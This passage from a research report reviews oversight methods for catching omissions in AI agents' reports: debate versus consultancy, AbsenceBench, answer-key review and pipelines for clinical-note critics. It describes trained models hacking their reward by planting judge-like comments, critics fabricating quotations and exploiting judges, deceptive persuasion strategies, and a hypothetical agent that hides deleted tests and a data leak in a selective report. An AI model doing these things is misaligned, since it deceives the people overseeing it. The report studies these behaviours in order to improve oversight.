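The 2023 experiment also found that more skilled debaters made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. A skilled advocate for a wrong answer is dangerous when nobody replies, but in a debate an equally skilled opponent argues for the right answer. This finding is one of the better reasons to prefer debate as AI systems become more persuasive. At the time, though, it held only for human debaters, since debate didn't help when GPT-4 took their place.

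Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Only the debaters could read the passage. The judges were people or weaker models, and a program marked which quotations matched the text. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as a result, which is encouraging because the arguments were selected only for persuasiveness.

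Two later studies support this finding but also complicate it. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate. But debate's advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers compared it with a pair of consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the debaters' instructions and keep the versions that won. In one run with ten questions, the correlation between a strategy's winning record and the judge's accuracy was 0.89. In a larger run, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the contest, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two rounds of selection.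 If selection continues long enough, the strategies that win may no longer be the ones that inform the judge.

### How low a bar is consultancy?

Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model earns a reward by convincing a rater and nobody argues against it. Its weakness as a source of advice is that a model can also convince people of false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a language model was equally persuasive for true and false claims when listeners weren't confident of the answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

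This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat when the judge already knows something. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time alone, and a consultant wins her over in half of the cases where she disagrees with it. A consultant arguing for the right answer raises her accuracy to 85%, and one arguing for a wrong answer lowers it to 35%. If the consultant's side depends on a coin toss, she averages

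$$\tfrac12(0.85)+\tfrac12(0.35)=60\%.$$

A debate that had no effect on the judge would leave her at 70%, ten points above consultancy. The problem disappears if she starts at 50%, because the gains and losses then cancel out. A judge who can't see the passage starts at roughly 50%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone. They used stronger models as debaters and weaker ones as judges, on tasks involving reading passages, mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. In most of these tasks the judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But Carro and colleagues point out that when the debaters had no extra information,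 debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone and could even reduce accuracy. The hidden-text results are the relevant ones for selective summaries, since the manager hasn't read the log.

### Debates without a private source

Carro and her co-authors also ran experiments with human judges in which the AI had no hidden text to quote as proof. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten technical subjects that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued either for both statements in a debate or for one of them in a consultancy, in turns of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 judges chose a statement, read the exchange, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

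The researchers ran similar tests with language models as judges. The table shows the results for people and for models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
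| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.38% | 76.56% | .041 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The percentages for people imply that 92 judged debates and that the number who were right rose from 38 to 53. This is decent evidence that debate weakened mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that the judges learned which statement was true. If they had all forgotten what they believed and tossed a coin to choose between the two statements, about 46 would have been right, and the chance of 53 or more being right would have been about 9%. After the exchange, the debate group was 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 15 points.

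Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. After debates, however, the more confident judges were more likely to be right. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who then discussed it in a group, 61.3% were right. Only about a quarter were at least 85% confident, and 75% of those were right. A manager who is still undecided after a debate should probably open the log.

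The manager who has read a selective report is like the judges who started with a mistaken belief, so it matters whether debate can correct such a belief. The results varied among model judges that the researchers instructed to hold a false belief about the subject. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions also told the judges to answer authentically from that viewpoint, so they may have kept some wrong answers because they were following instructions.

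Groups of people did better than individuals. When the researchers combined people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = .028). Discussion among the judges added nothing. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of identical models, and seven judges did no better than three. When these panels discussed their verdicts, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, though this was clear only with seven judges.

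The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits the results for models that already knew most of the answers and had little to gain. It also suggests that debate should help more with a hidden log than with general knowledge, if the debaters can show the judge what the log contains.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a fairer version of consultancy, which they call open consultancy. A model solves a problem and then argues for its own solution, so it doesn't have to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. In the debate, a critic also reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. In both cases, a weaker model sees the problem and the solution and judges whether the solution is correct. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

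The researchers scored the judge with macro-$F_1$, the average of two $F_1$ scores, one for recognizing correct solutions and one for recognizing wrong ones. Debate raised this score significantly for three of the five pairs of debater and judge. The gains were 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and 7 to 14 for a pair of Qwen models, depending on the judge's instructions. The other two pairs, both made up of smaller open models, did not improve.

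Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. For the three pairs that benefited, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A manager whose reports are mostly sound needs detection to improve in this way, with little change in the false-alarm rate.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges that didn't benefit also did less checking of their own. In the sample the researchers reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 16–31% with a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an expanded account that adds mathematics problems, describes the pattern as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach.

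The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. On the programming problems, two consultants still did worse than debate. Two consultants did nearly as well as a debate in the hidden-passage experiment, but there they had to argue for opposite answers. Here the second consultant solved the problem independently and had no reason to look for faults in the first one's solution. The judge seems to need someone whose job is to examine the answer, and one statement from that person may be enough.

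### Training models to win

The 2018 proposal was to train models by debate, but most experiments so far have used models without this training. During training, a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly).

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. In the baseline, the model plays a role called Alice and writes a solution, which a weaker model judges eight times. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of those verdicts in her favor. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who criticizes the solution before the judge decides and earns $1-r$. If six of the eight verdicts favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to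 measure what the model had learned, not to train it.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in her solutions that looked like the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell.

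With Bob in place, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without him, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap from 72.6%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, in a task without known answers, such as summarizing a long log, the trainers couldn't see when accuracy peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

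But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. They think training by debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless a rule like this restrains them, and they acknowledge that the limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. The limit may be less of a problem for pointing out an omitted fact, since "the agent deleted 37 tests; see line 48,210" is short.

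With an even weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had fewer than 50 words for its verdict, Bob often made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. The judge tended to believe him, although it could have checked the solution. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy nearly back to the stronger judge's level. This differs from what Elasky and co-authors found, but they tested models without debate training, whose critics had never practiced bluffing. Certified quotations like those in the hidden-passage experiments would prevent made-up quotations, and a program can check quotations from a log just as easily.

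The researchers also tested whether Bob knew more than he could convey. They used the correct answers to train him either to say whether a solution was right or to convince the judge of the truth. He learned the first task reasonably well but made slow progress on the second. A rival that notices the deleted tests may likewise fail to persuade a judge who has already made up her mind, and training may do little to fix that.

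Other attempts at training have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Exploitation of the judge also got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had restricted how long it could reason. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long texts. They reported misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

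### Omissions nobody has raised

Most of these experiments give the judge a question and two answers, one of them correct, so the debaters know what to look for. If the question is why a character left home, the honest debater can search the story for the reason and quote it. The reader of a selective summary has no such question to guide a search for what was left out.

A manager can supply the question by asking for a debate on whether to release the software. The debater arguing for waiting has a strong incentive to find the deleted tests, and the hidden-passage experiments suggest that the manager would judge better if she heard about them. But the debaters may not mention a fact that helps neither side. If the agent had also sent a list of customers to an outside address during testing, the manager could hear an excellent debate, choose correctly, and never learn that she needs to notify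 those customers.

The critics in the two 2026 experiments on solutions to problems had a more open task, because they had no opposing answer to defend and had to find the fault in a solution themselves. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, and these objections convinced the judge. This is the closest these experiments come to exposing an omission. But a skipped step is easier to notice than a missing fact, because the lines before and after it don't connect, while a report that leaves out the deleted tests can still read smoothly.

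The manager could make the search for omissions part of a debate by asking whether the report leaves out anything that would change her decision. But it is hard to decide how to reward the side that says yes. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more by objecting, and by late in training he rarely conceded. The critics in Elasky's experiment were free to agree, but most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports conceal a deletion. A critic that exposed nine of them would save the manager 1,260,000, but if it also persuaded her to wait on 18 of the 90 sound reports, it would cost her the same amount.

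An experiment to test whether debate exposes omissions would give both debaters the full log and the judge only a report that is accurate but leaves out one important fact. The researchers would not tell the debaters which fact was missing or assign them a decision to argue about. They would count how often either debater raised the missing fact, how often the judge acted on it, and how often a debater raised a false objection to a complete report and the judge believed it. None of the debate experiments described here combined these conditions, so their accuracy figures can't be read as detection rates for omissions.

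## Tests with planted omissions: can a model notice what is missing?

Planting omissions is a more direct way to measure how often a model detects them. A researcher removes something from a text and asks the model what is missing. The researcher already knows the answer, so nobody has to judge whether the model found a real gap. As a baseline, the researcher can add something to the same text and ask what is extra. If the model finds the additions but misses the removals, the length or difficulty of the text can't fully explain the misses.

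### Removing lines from a text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple version of the task. It removes about a tenth of the lines from a document, gives a model both the original and the shortened version, and asks it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens. In the prompt for the poems, a student recites from memory and wants to know which lines they missed.

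The researchers scored the answers with $F_1$, the measure used earlier for models that admitted to secret objectives. Here $D$ is the share of the removed lines that the model lists, and $P$ is the share of the lines it lists that really are missing. The score penalizes a model that pads its answer. Suppose a poem has 200 lines and the researcher removes 20. A model that recites the whole poem lists all 20, so $D$ is 100%, but $P$ is only 10%, which gives

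$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.10\times1.00}{0.10+1.00}\approx18\%.$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average $F_1$ score of the 14 models, 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. For comparison, the researchers added lines about Harry Potter characters to the poems and pull requests and asked three of the models to find them. The table gives these scores in percent, along with $F_1$ scores from a later test in which the researchers marked each gap.

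| Model | Poems: lines added | Poems: lines removed | Poems: removed, gaps marked | Code: lines added | Code: lines removed | Code: removed, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 87.4 | 97.1 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 50.4 | 92.1 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 86.2 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

Fu and colleagues report an average drop of 56.9%, which is the mean of six percentage-point differences between scores on added and removed lines. The mean score was about 96% for added lines and about 39% for removed lines, and the differences ranged from 26 to 69 points.

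The comparison probably overstates how much harder missing lines are to find than added ones. The prompt told the models that the added lines were about Harry Potter, and such a line stands out in an old poem or a piece of code. A model could spot it without looking at the original. To find a missing line, it has to compare two texts that both read normally. Adding lines by the same poet would have made a fairer baseline.

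In another variant, the researchers removed between none and half of the lines. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging if a summary hides only one important fact. The researchers suspect that long runs of missing lines are easier to reproduce than scattered ones. The scoring may also explain part of the effect. A model that finds 80% of the missing lines and always lists five wrong ones scores 84% when 50 lines are missing but 57% when five are.

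### Why a gap is hard to see

The proposed explanation is based on attention, the mechanism for drawing on earlier text in transformers, the networks behind most current language models. At each step the model computes a query, compares it with a key for each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. An added line has keys that a query can match, but a removed line has keys only in the original, so there is nothing to match at the gap in the shortened version. To detect the omission, the model would have to check whether each original line has a counterpart there.

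To test this, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" at every gap. Average scores across the three kinds of text rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Marking each gap with a row of ten underscores helped less. The researchers' main reported figure, a 35.7% improvement, is relative to the original scores and averages the results for both kinds of marker.

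These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. The researchers didn't examine attention patterns, and markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps. Even with markers, no model scored above 65% on pull requests, so something else must also go wrong. Still, the result supports using a report form with a line for deleted or disabled tests, because a line left blank is still text that a critic model can read.

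Letting the models reason before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%, but took about 8,000 extra tokens per answer. The models may have been rewriting the whole document to find the gaps. That wouldn't work for a summary, because its lines don't match up with lines in the source.

A simple program could get a perfect score on this test by comparing the two versions, but it couldn't decide which of a report's many omissions matter. Fu and colleagues therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. A model could score 100% and still be a poor critic of summaries. The models they tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe models in use in late 2026.

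### Missing entries and missing rules

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied omissions that a reviewer can't find by comparing two versions of a text. Language models now write many of the answer keys that people use to grade other models, and a key that lacks a valid answer causes correct work to be marked wrong. The researchers took 240 keys from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each key listed the words that fit a given definition. A model reviewed each key in three versions: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two valid words removed. It had to say which words to remove and which to add.

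Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the wrong words but restored only 10% of the missing ones. The 14B version caught 86% and restored 15%. The 72B version also caught 86% and restored 38%, largely because it guessed more. It proposed 5.5 unneeded words for each intact key, about five times as many as the smaller models. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of these words may have been correct.

To rule out that problem, the researchers repeated the test with complete answers. The reviewer, now GPT-5.1, saw a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word fitting the rule. Finding a missing word required only going down the list.

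| What GPT-5.1 did, over 114 lists | When the key had that error | When the key was intact | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a wrong word | 94% | 64% | 30 points (22 to 40) |
| Added a missing word | 64% | 54% | 9 points (−1 to 20) |

The reviewer was nearly as likely to propose an addition when nothing was missing. If half the keys were incomplete, these rates imply that a proposed addition would raise the chance that a key was incomplete from 50% to about 54%. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the reviewer, because any addition to an intact key counts as a false alarm, while an addition to an incomplete key counts as a success only if it supplies the right word. But a reader who sees only the proposed addition still learns little from it.

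The ratio of six or seven to one between wrong and missing words comes from the weakest review condition, a single small model with no supporting material. The raw rates for GPT-5.1 are much closer together, and a reviewer with better resources might narrow the difference further. Chen and colleagues also found that omissions in model-written keys outnumbered wrong entries by ten to one in a production system with 43,227 scored items. That count depends on what the judges thought belonged in each key.

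Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, report a similar contrast for rules that govern software. Language models almost always found contradictory rules, but they found a missing rule in only 3 of 10 reviews of sets with 64 rules, and in none of the reviews of code or prompts. With only ten reviews, the true rate for the 64-rule sets could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In a separate pilot, gpt-oss-20B compared changed decisions with the written reason for the change. It found a planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews and made no complaint in 29 of 30 reviews of sound changes, but the errors in that pilot were obvious and present in the text. Handschuh and colleagues recommend using a model's review in addition to automatic checks.

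### Why a review can't prove that nothing is missing

Chen and colleagues argue that better judgment alone wouldn't solve this problem. A reviewer who could name any word and always learn correctly whether it belongs in the key could expose every wrong entry by asking about each word in the key. But to expose a missing entry, the reviewer would have to think of the word first, so failing to think of one wouldn't prove that the key is complete.

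Let $\hat S$ be the key, and let $w$ be a word outside it. The set of valid answers might be $\hat S$ or $\hat S\cup\{w\}$. The reviewer gets the same answer in both cases for every word except $w$, so they can't tell whether the key is complete unless they ask about $w$.

A critic or human who reads only the coding agent's report can't certify that it omits nothing, since the same report could follow a session with no deletions or one with 37. They may still notice an omission.

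The argument depends on the reviewer being unable to check every possible omission and not knowing how many entries there should be. A manager can sometimes change both conditions. If she counted the tests before and after the job, for example, she would learn that 37 are gone but not which ones. A critic with the log has a finite list of possible omissions and can go through it, for example by listing the important facts before reading the report, as researchers have tried with clinical notes. The critic still has to read the log and judge what matters. GPT-5.1's trouble with 15 visible words suggests that access to the log won't be enough unless the critic checks each entry.

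Chen and colleagues also point out that if each round of review only removes mistakes, the key becomes more accurate but never more complete. Likewise, several fact checks could remove every false sentence from an agent's report and leave all of its omissions. A manager who knew about the checks might well trust the report more.

### When reasoning helps

The models in this study were better at judging single entries than at writing a complete list. Given 15 words and a rule, GPT-5.1 scored 93% when it judged the words one at a time and 67% when it listed all the words that fit. When the researchers let it reason first, it scored 98% at both. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 88% to 96% at writing the list when it reasoned first. Reasoning probably helped because the model could apply the rule to each word in turn.

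A model can also write the rule as a small program instead of applying it itself. Three Qwen models had $F_1$ scores of 26% to 48% when they listed the right words themselves, but the programs they wrote scored 98% to nearly 100%. This would work for omissions that a simple rule can describe. For example, a critic could write its own version of the program described earlier, which checks the log for destructive commands that the agent didn't mention.

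Other sets, such as the tests for a program, have no such rule. When models wrote tests from a description of what a program should do, the tests rejected many correct programs. Reasoning reduced the gap between judging programs and writing tests for them from 27 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but gave GPT-5.1 no improvement. Deciding which facts a manager needs is more like writing tests than finding double letters. Because the experiments measured how well models write a set, they are only indirect evidence that reasoning would help a model review one.

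Li and colleagues' news-preview study from the first section comes closer to testing whether a model can judge importance, since a headline and an image leave out almost the whole article. It used real previews instead of planted omissions. Two language models labeled each preview as misleading or sound, and the researchers kept only the previews on which the models agreed. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels. Dropping the disputed previews probably made the test easier than judging ordinary ones.

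The "Thinking" version of the small Qwen model caught many more misleading previews but also raised many more false alarms. Both versions of the largest Qwen model caught 76% of the misleading previews, but reasoning raised the false-alarm rate from 4% to 19%. The researchers believe that reasoning models exaggerate harmless differences between the preview and the article until they look misleading.

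Training for the specific task worked better. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to compare what a reader would conclude from the preview with what the article supports. It caught 88% of the misleading previews, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. Its training and test examples came from the same collection and labeling process, so it might do worse on agents' reports. In the same study, models could repair most misleading headlines when given an explanation of the problem, but only 17% when told only that the headline was misleading, so a critic should name the omission.

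### Claims that something is missing when it isn't

Critics also report omissions that don't exist. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and all had access to the papers' supplementary files and code.

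The scientists wrote 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews. In 37 of them, they complained that the AI had called something missing that was in the paper. This was the third most common weakness, after ignorance of a field's customs and excessive demands. The 37 comments don't give an error rate, because the scientists chose what to comment on. They judged 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms incorrect or unclear for any reason, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 21% for the worst.

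In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of future air quality in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, so the criticism sounded knowledgeable. But the manuscript described a correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496.

Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the way AI agents handle long material. When the text exceeds what the model can hold at once, the agent summarizes what it has read so far and may lose details. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the reviewer's own summary left out something that the reviewer then reported as missing from the paper. A critic reading a long agent log could lose details in the same way, and then overlook the deleted tests or claim that the report omits something it states.

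False claims of this kind take time to refute because someone has to find the passage the critic missed. The scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms, some of them twice, or between seven and ten minutes each, including time to rate their importance and evidence. An agent's report is usually much shorter than a scientific paper, so a manager can quickly check whether it mentions a fact. She may need longer to decide whether a missing fact matters.

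In the earlier example, with 10 concealed deletions in 100 reports, the ordinary version of the small Qwen model raised about nine flags, four of them real, and the "Thinking" version raised about 36, seven of them real. Suppose the manager has time to investigate only ten flags. With the ordinary version, she can check every flag and finds four deletions. With the "Thinking" version, she has to pick ten at random and finds about two deletions, because the other eight or so flags are false alarms. The version with the higher detection rate therefore exposes about half as many deletions, and she may also start ignoring its flags.

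Asking several AI critics won't necessarily help her choose which flags to investigate. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different AI reviewers, about 21% of pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for human reviewers. Two AI critics may therefore agree because they share a blind spot. It would help more if each flag quoted both the log entry and the sentence in the report that comes closest to mentioning it. She could then dismiss a false claim of omission in seconds and focus on the facts that are missing.

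## A test on clinical notes: listing the facts before checking the summary

As Chen and colleagues argued, a reviewer has to think of a missing entry before they can expose it. A critic with the source record can do this methodically by listing the record's important facts and then looking for each one in the summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on notes from medical consultations.

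AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file, so the transcript is the source record and the note is the summary. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial scribes, describes a consultation in which the clinician prescribed a drug and asked about allergies. The patient answered, but the note doesn't mention allergies. The usual check for such gaps is a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. Fox and his co-authors call this model a judge, but this report calls it a critic model.

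### Building notes with one known gap

Public collections pair consultation transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but these notes can't serve as an answer key. When the researchers had a model compare 98 of them with their transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. The clinicians didn't necessarily write poor notes, since the audit was strict and one collection's notes are short by design.

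The researchers therefore built the key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and further model calls removed trivia and anything the transcript didn't support. The researchers tested this method on consultations they had written themselves, along with their own lists of facts. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts in the 27 lists that passed these checks. The researchers then repaired the clinicians' notes until they contained the main listed facts, although 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check. Finally, they copied the sound notes and put one error in each copy.

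This produced 500 pairs, each containing a flawed note and a sound version of it. The main tests used 495 pairs, from 112 consultations. In 293 of those pairs the flawed note is missing a fact, and in the other 202 it contains something added or altered.

Each error is graded critical, supporting or peripheral. An error is critical if a competent doctor reading the note would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it weakens the record but probably wouldn't change the patient's care, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence. The critical grade is close to the definition of a decision-relevant omission, though nobody estimated how much harm each error would do.

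Models graded severity inconsistently until they had written definitions to follow. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 for two models without definitions and 0.66 for two models with them. The second pair came from different companies and graded more items, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement. When the graders disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade.

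Removing a fact was harder than expected because the repaired clinical notes stated 32% of the facts more than once. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. So they also included partial removals. The fact is completely gone from 150 notes, a fragment of it remains in 86, and in 57 the main statement is gone but a full restatement survives elsewhere. For example, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusions still mention. A critic that reads the conclusions may not flag the finding as missing, but a doctor who checks only the examination section won't see it.

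### Critics that read the whole note at once

The researchers first tested critics that read the transcript and the note and gave one overall judgment. To measure whether such a critic can tell a flawed note from its sound twin, they used paired discrimination:

$$A=P(x_f<x_s)+\tfrac12P(x_f=x_s),$$

where $x_f$ is the critic's score for the flawed note and $x_s$ its score for the sound one. A critic that always scores the flawed note lower gets 1, and one that tosses a coin or gives every note the same score gets 0.5.

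The eight versions of the critic all used GPT-5.4 and differed in three ways. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Each version gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers averaged. The last two columns of the table show results from giving the critic one note at a time.

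| What the critic checks | Answer | Times asked | $A$, added or altered content | $A$, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
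| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and gaps | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and gaps | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every version was good at spotting added or altered content and poor at spotting omissions, the same contrast that AbsenceBench found with poems and code. Even the best version scored only 0.690 when the fact was completely gone and 0.526 when a restatement survived. These scores also overstate how useful the critics would be, because a real reader has no sound version of the summary for comparison. Fox and his co-authors call detection usable if it clearly exceeds the false-alarm rate and that rate is at most 10%. None of the eight versions met this standard.

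### Five attempts to improve the critic

The table includes three of the remedies the researchers tried. Telling the critic to look for gaps raised detection in every comparison, but false alarms rose too. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates.

When the scored critic that looked for gaps was asked eight times instead of once, its paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634. Ties fell from 63% of pairs to 41%. The critic rated the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs, up from 27%, but it also ranked 16% of pairs the wrong way round, up from 10%.

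The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they also tested a critic from the company's production system. The critic's prompt contained the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors." Removing the passages that excluded omissions lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions then raised it to 25.6%. With all three prompts, the critic wrongly flagged 12.1% of the sound notes, which was above the researchers' limit for false alarms.

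Finally, they used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that do better. Its best rewrite of the whole-note critic raised paired discrimination by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 unseen consultations, the gain was only 0.4 points, and detection fell from 13.0% to 8.4%. Another search improved a different critic by 5.2 points during selection but made it 2.3 points worse on the unseen cases. Neither the 0.4-point gain nor the 2.3-point loss was distinguishable from chance, so improvements from tuning a critic on a few dozen examples may not carry over to new cases.

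These failures partly reflect the model and its settings. GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning in all of these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the same prompt as the scored critic that looked for gaps and was asked once. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the sound ones, which is usable by the researchers' standard. Gemini couldn't run without some reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of reasoning. Gemini was still much better at detecting added or altered content (0.961) than omissions (0.683).

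### Turning one open question into many small ones

The method that worked replaces "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 for each note.
2. GPT-5.5 checks the list against the transcript, drops unsupported or duplicate facts, and grades the rest by severity. About 38 remain.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the severity grades, which might influence how hard it looks.
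4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overrule a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact.
5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

On the 495 pairs, this pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions, 39.7% of the notes with critical omissions, and 2.7% of the sound notes. Each flag names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and includes the supporting quotation from the transcript.

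The flagging rule caught more flawed notes than a cutoff based on the share of facts each note contains. On 47 consultations set aside for testing, the rule caught 20.6% of the flawed notes and the cutoff caught 7.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A cutoff has little room to separate sound notes from notes with omissions, because losing one fact out of 38 lowers the share by less than three points. In the tests, sound notes contained an average of 95.3% of the facts, compared with 92.9% for notes with omissions. Extending the rule to supporting facts would raise detection on the full set to 59.0%, but it would also raise false alarms to 35.7%, because good notes often leave such facts out.

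Listing facts first predates the test by Fox and colleagues. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) introduced MED-OMIT, which splits the source into facts, marks each one as included or omitted, and weights it by importance. MED-OMIT was designed to measure how well models summarize. Fox and colleagues used the individual verdicts to decide which notes a person should look at, and measured the false alarms.

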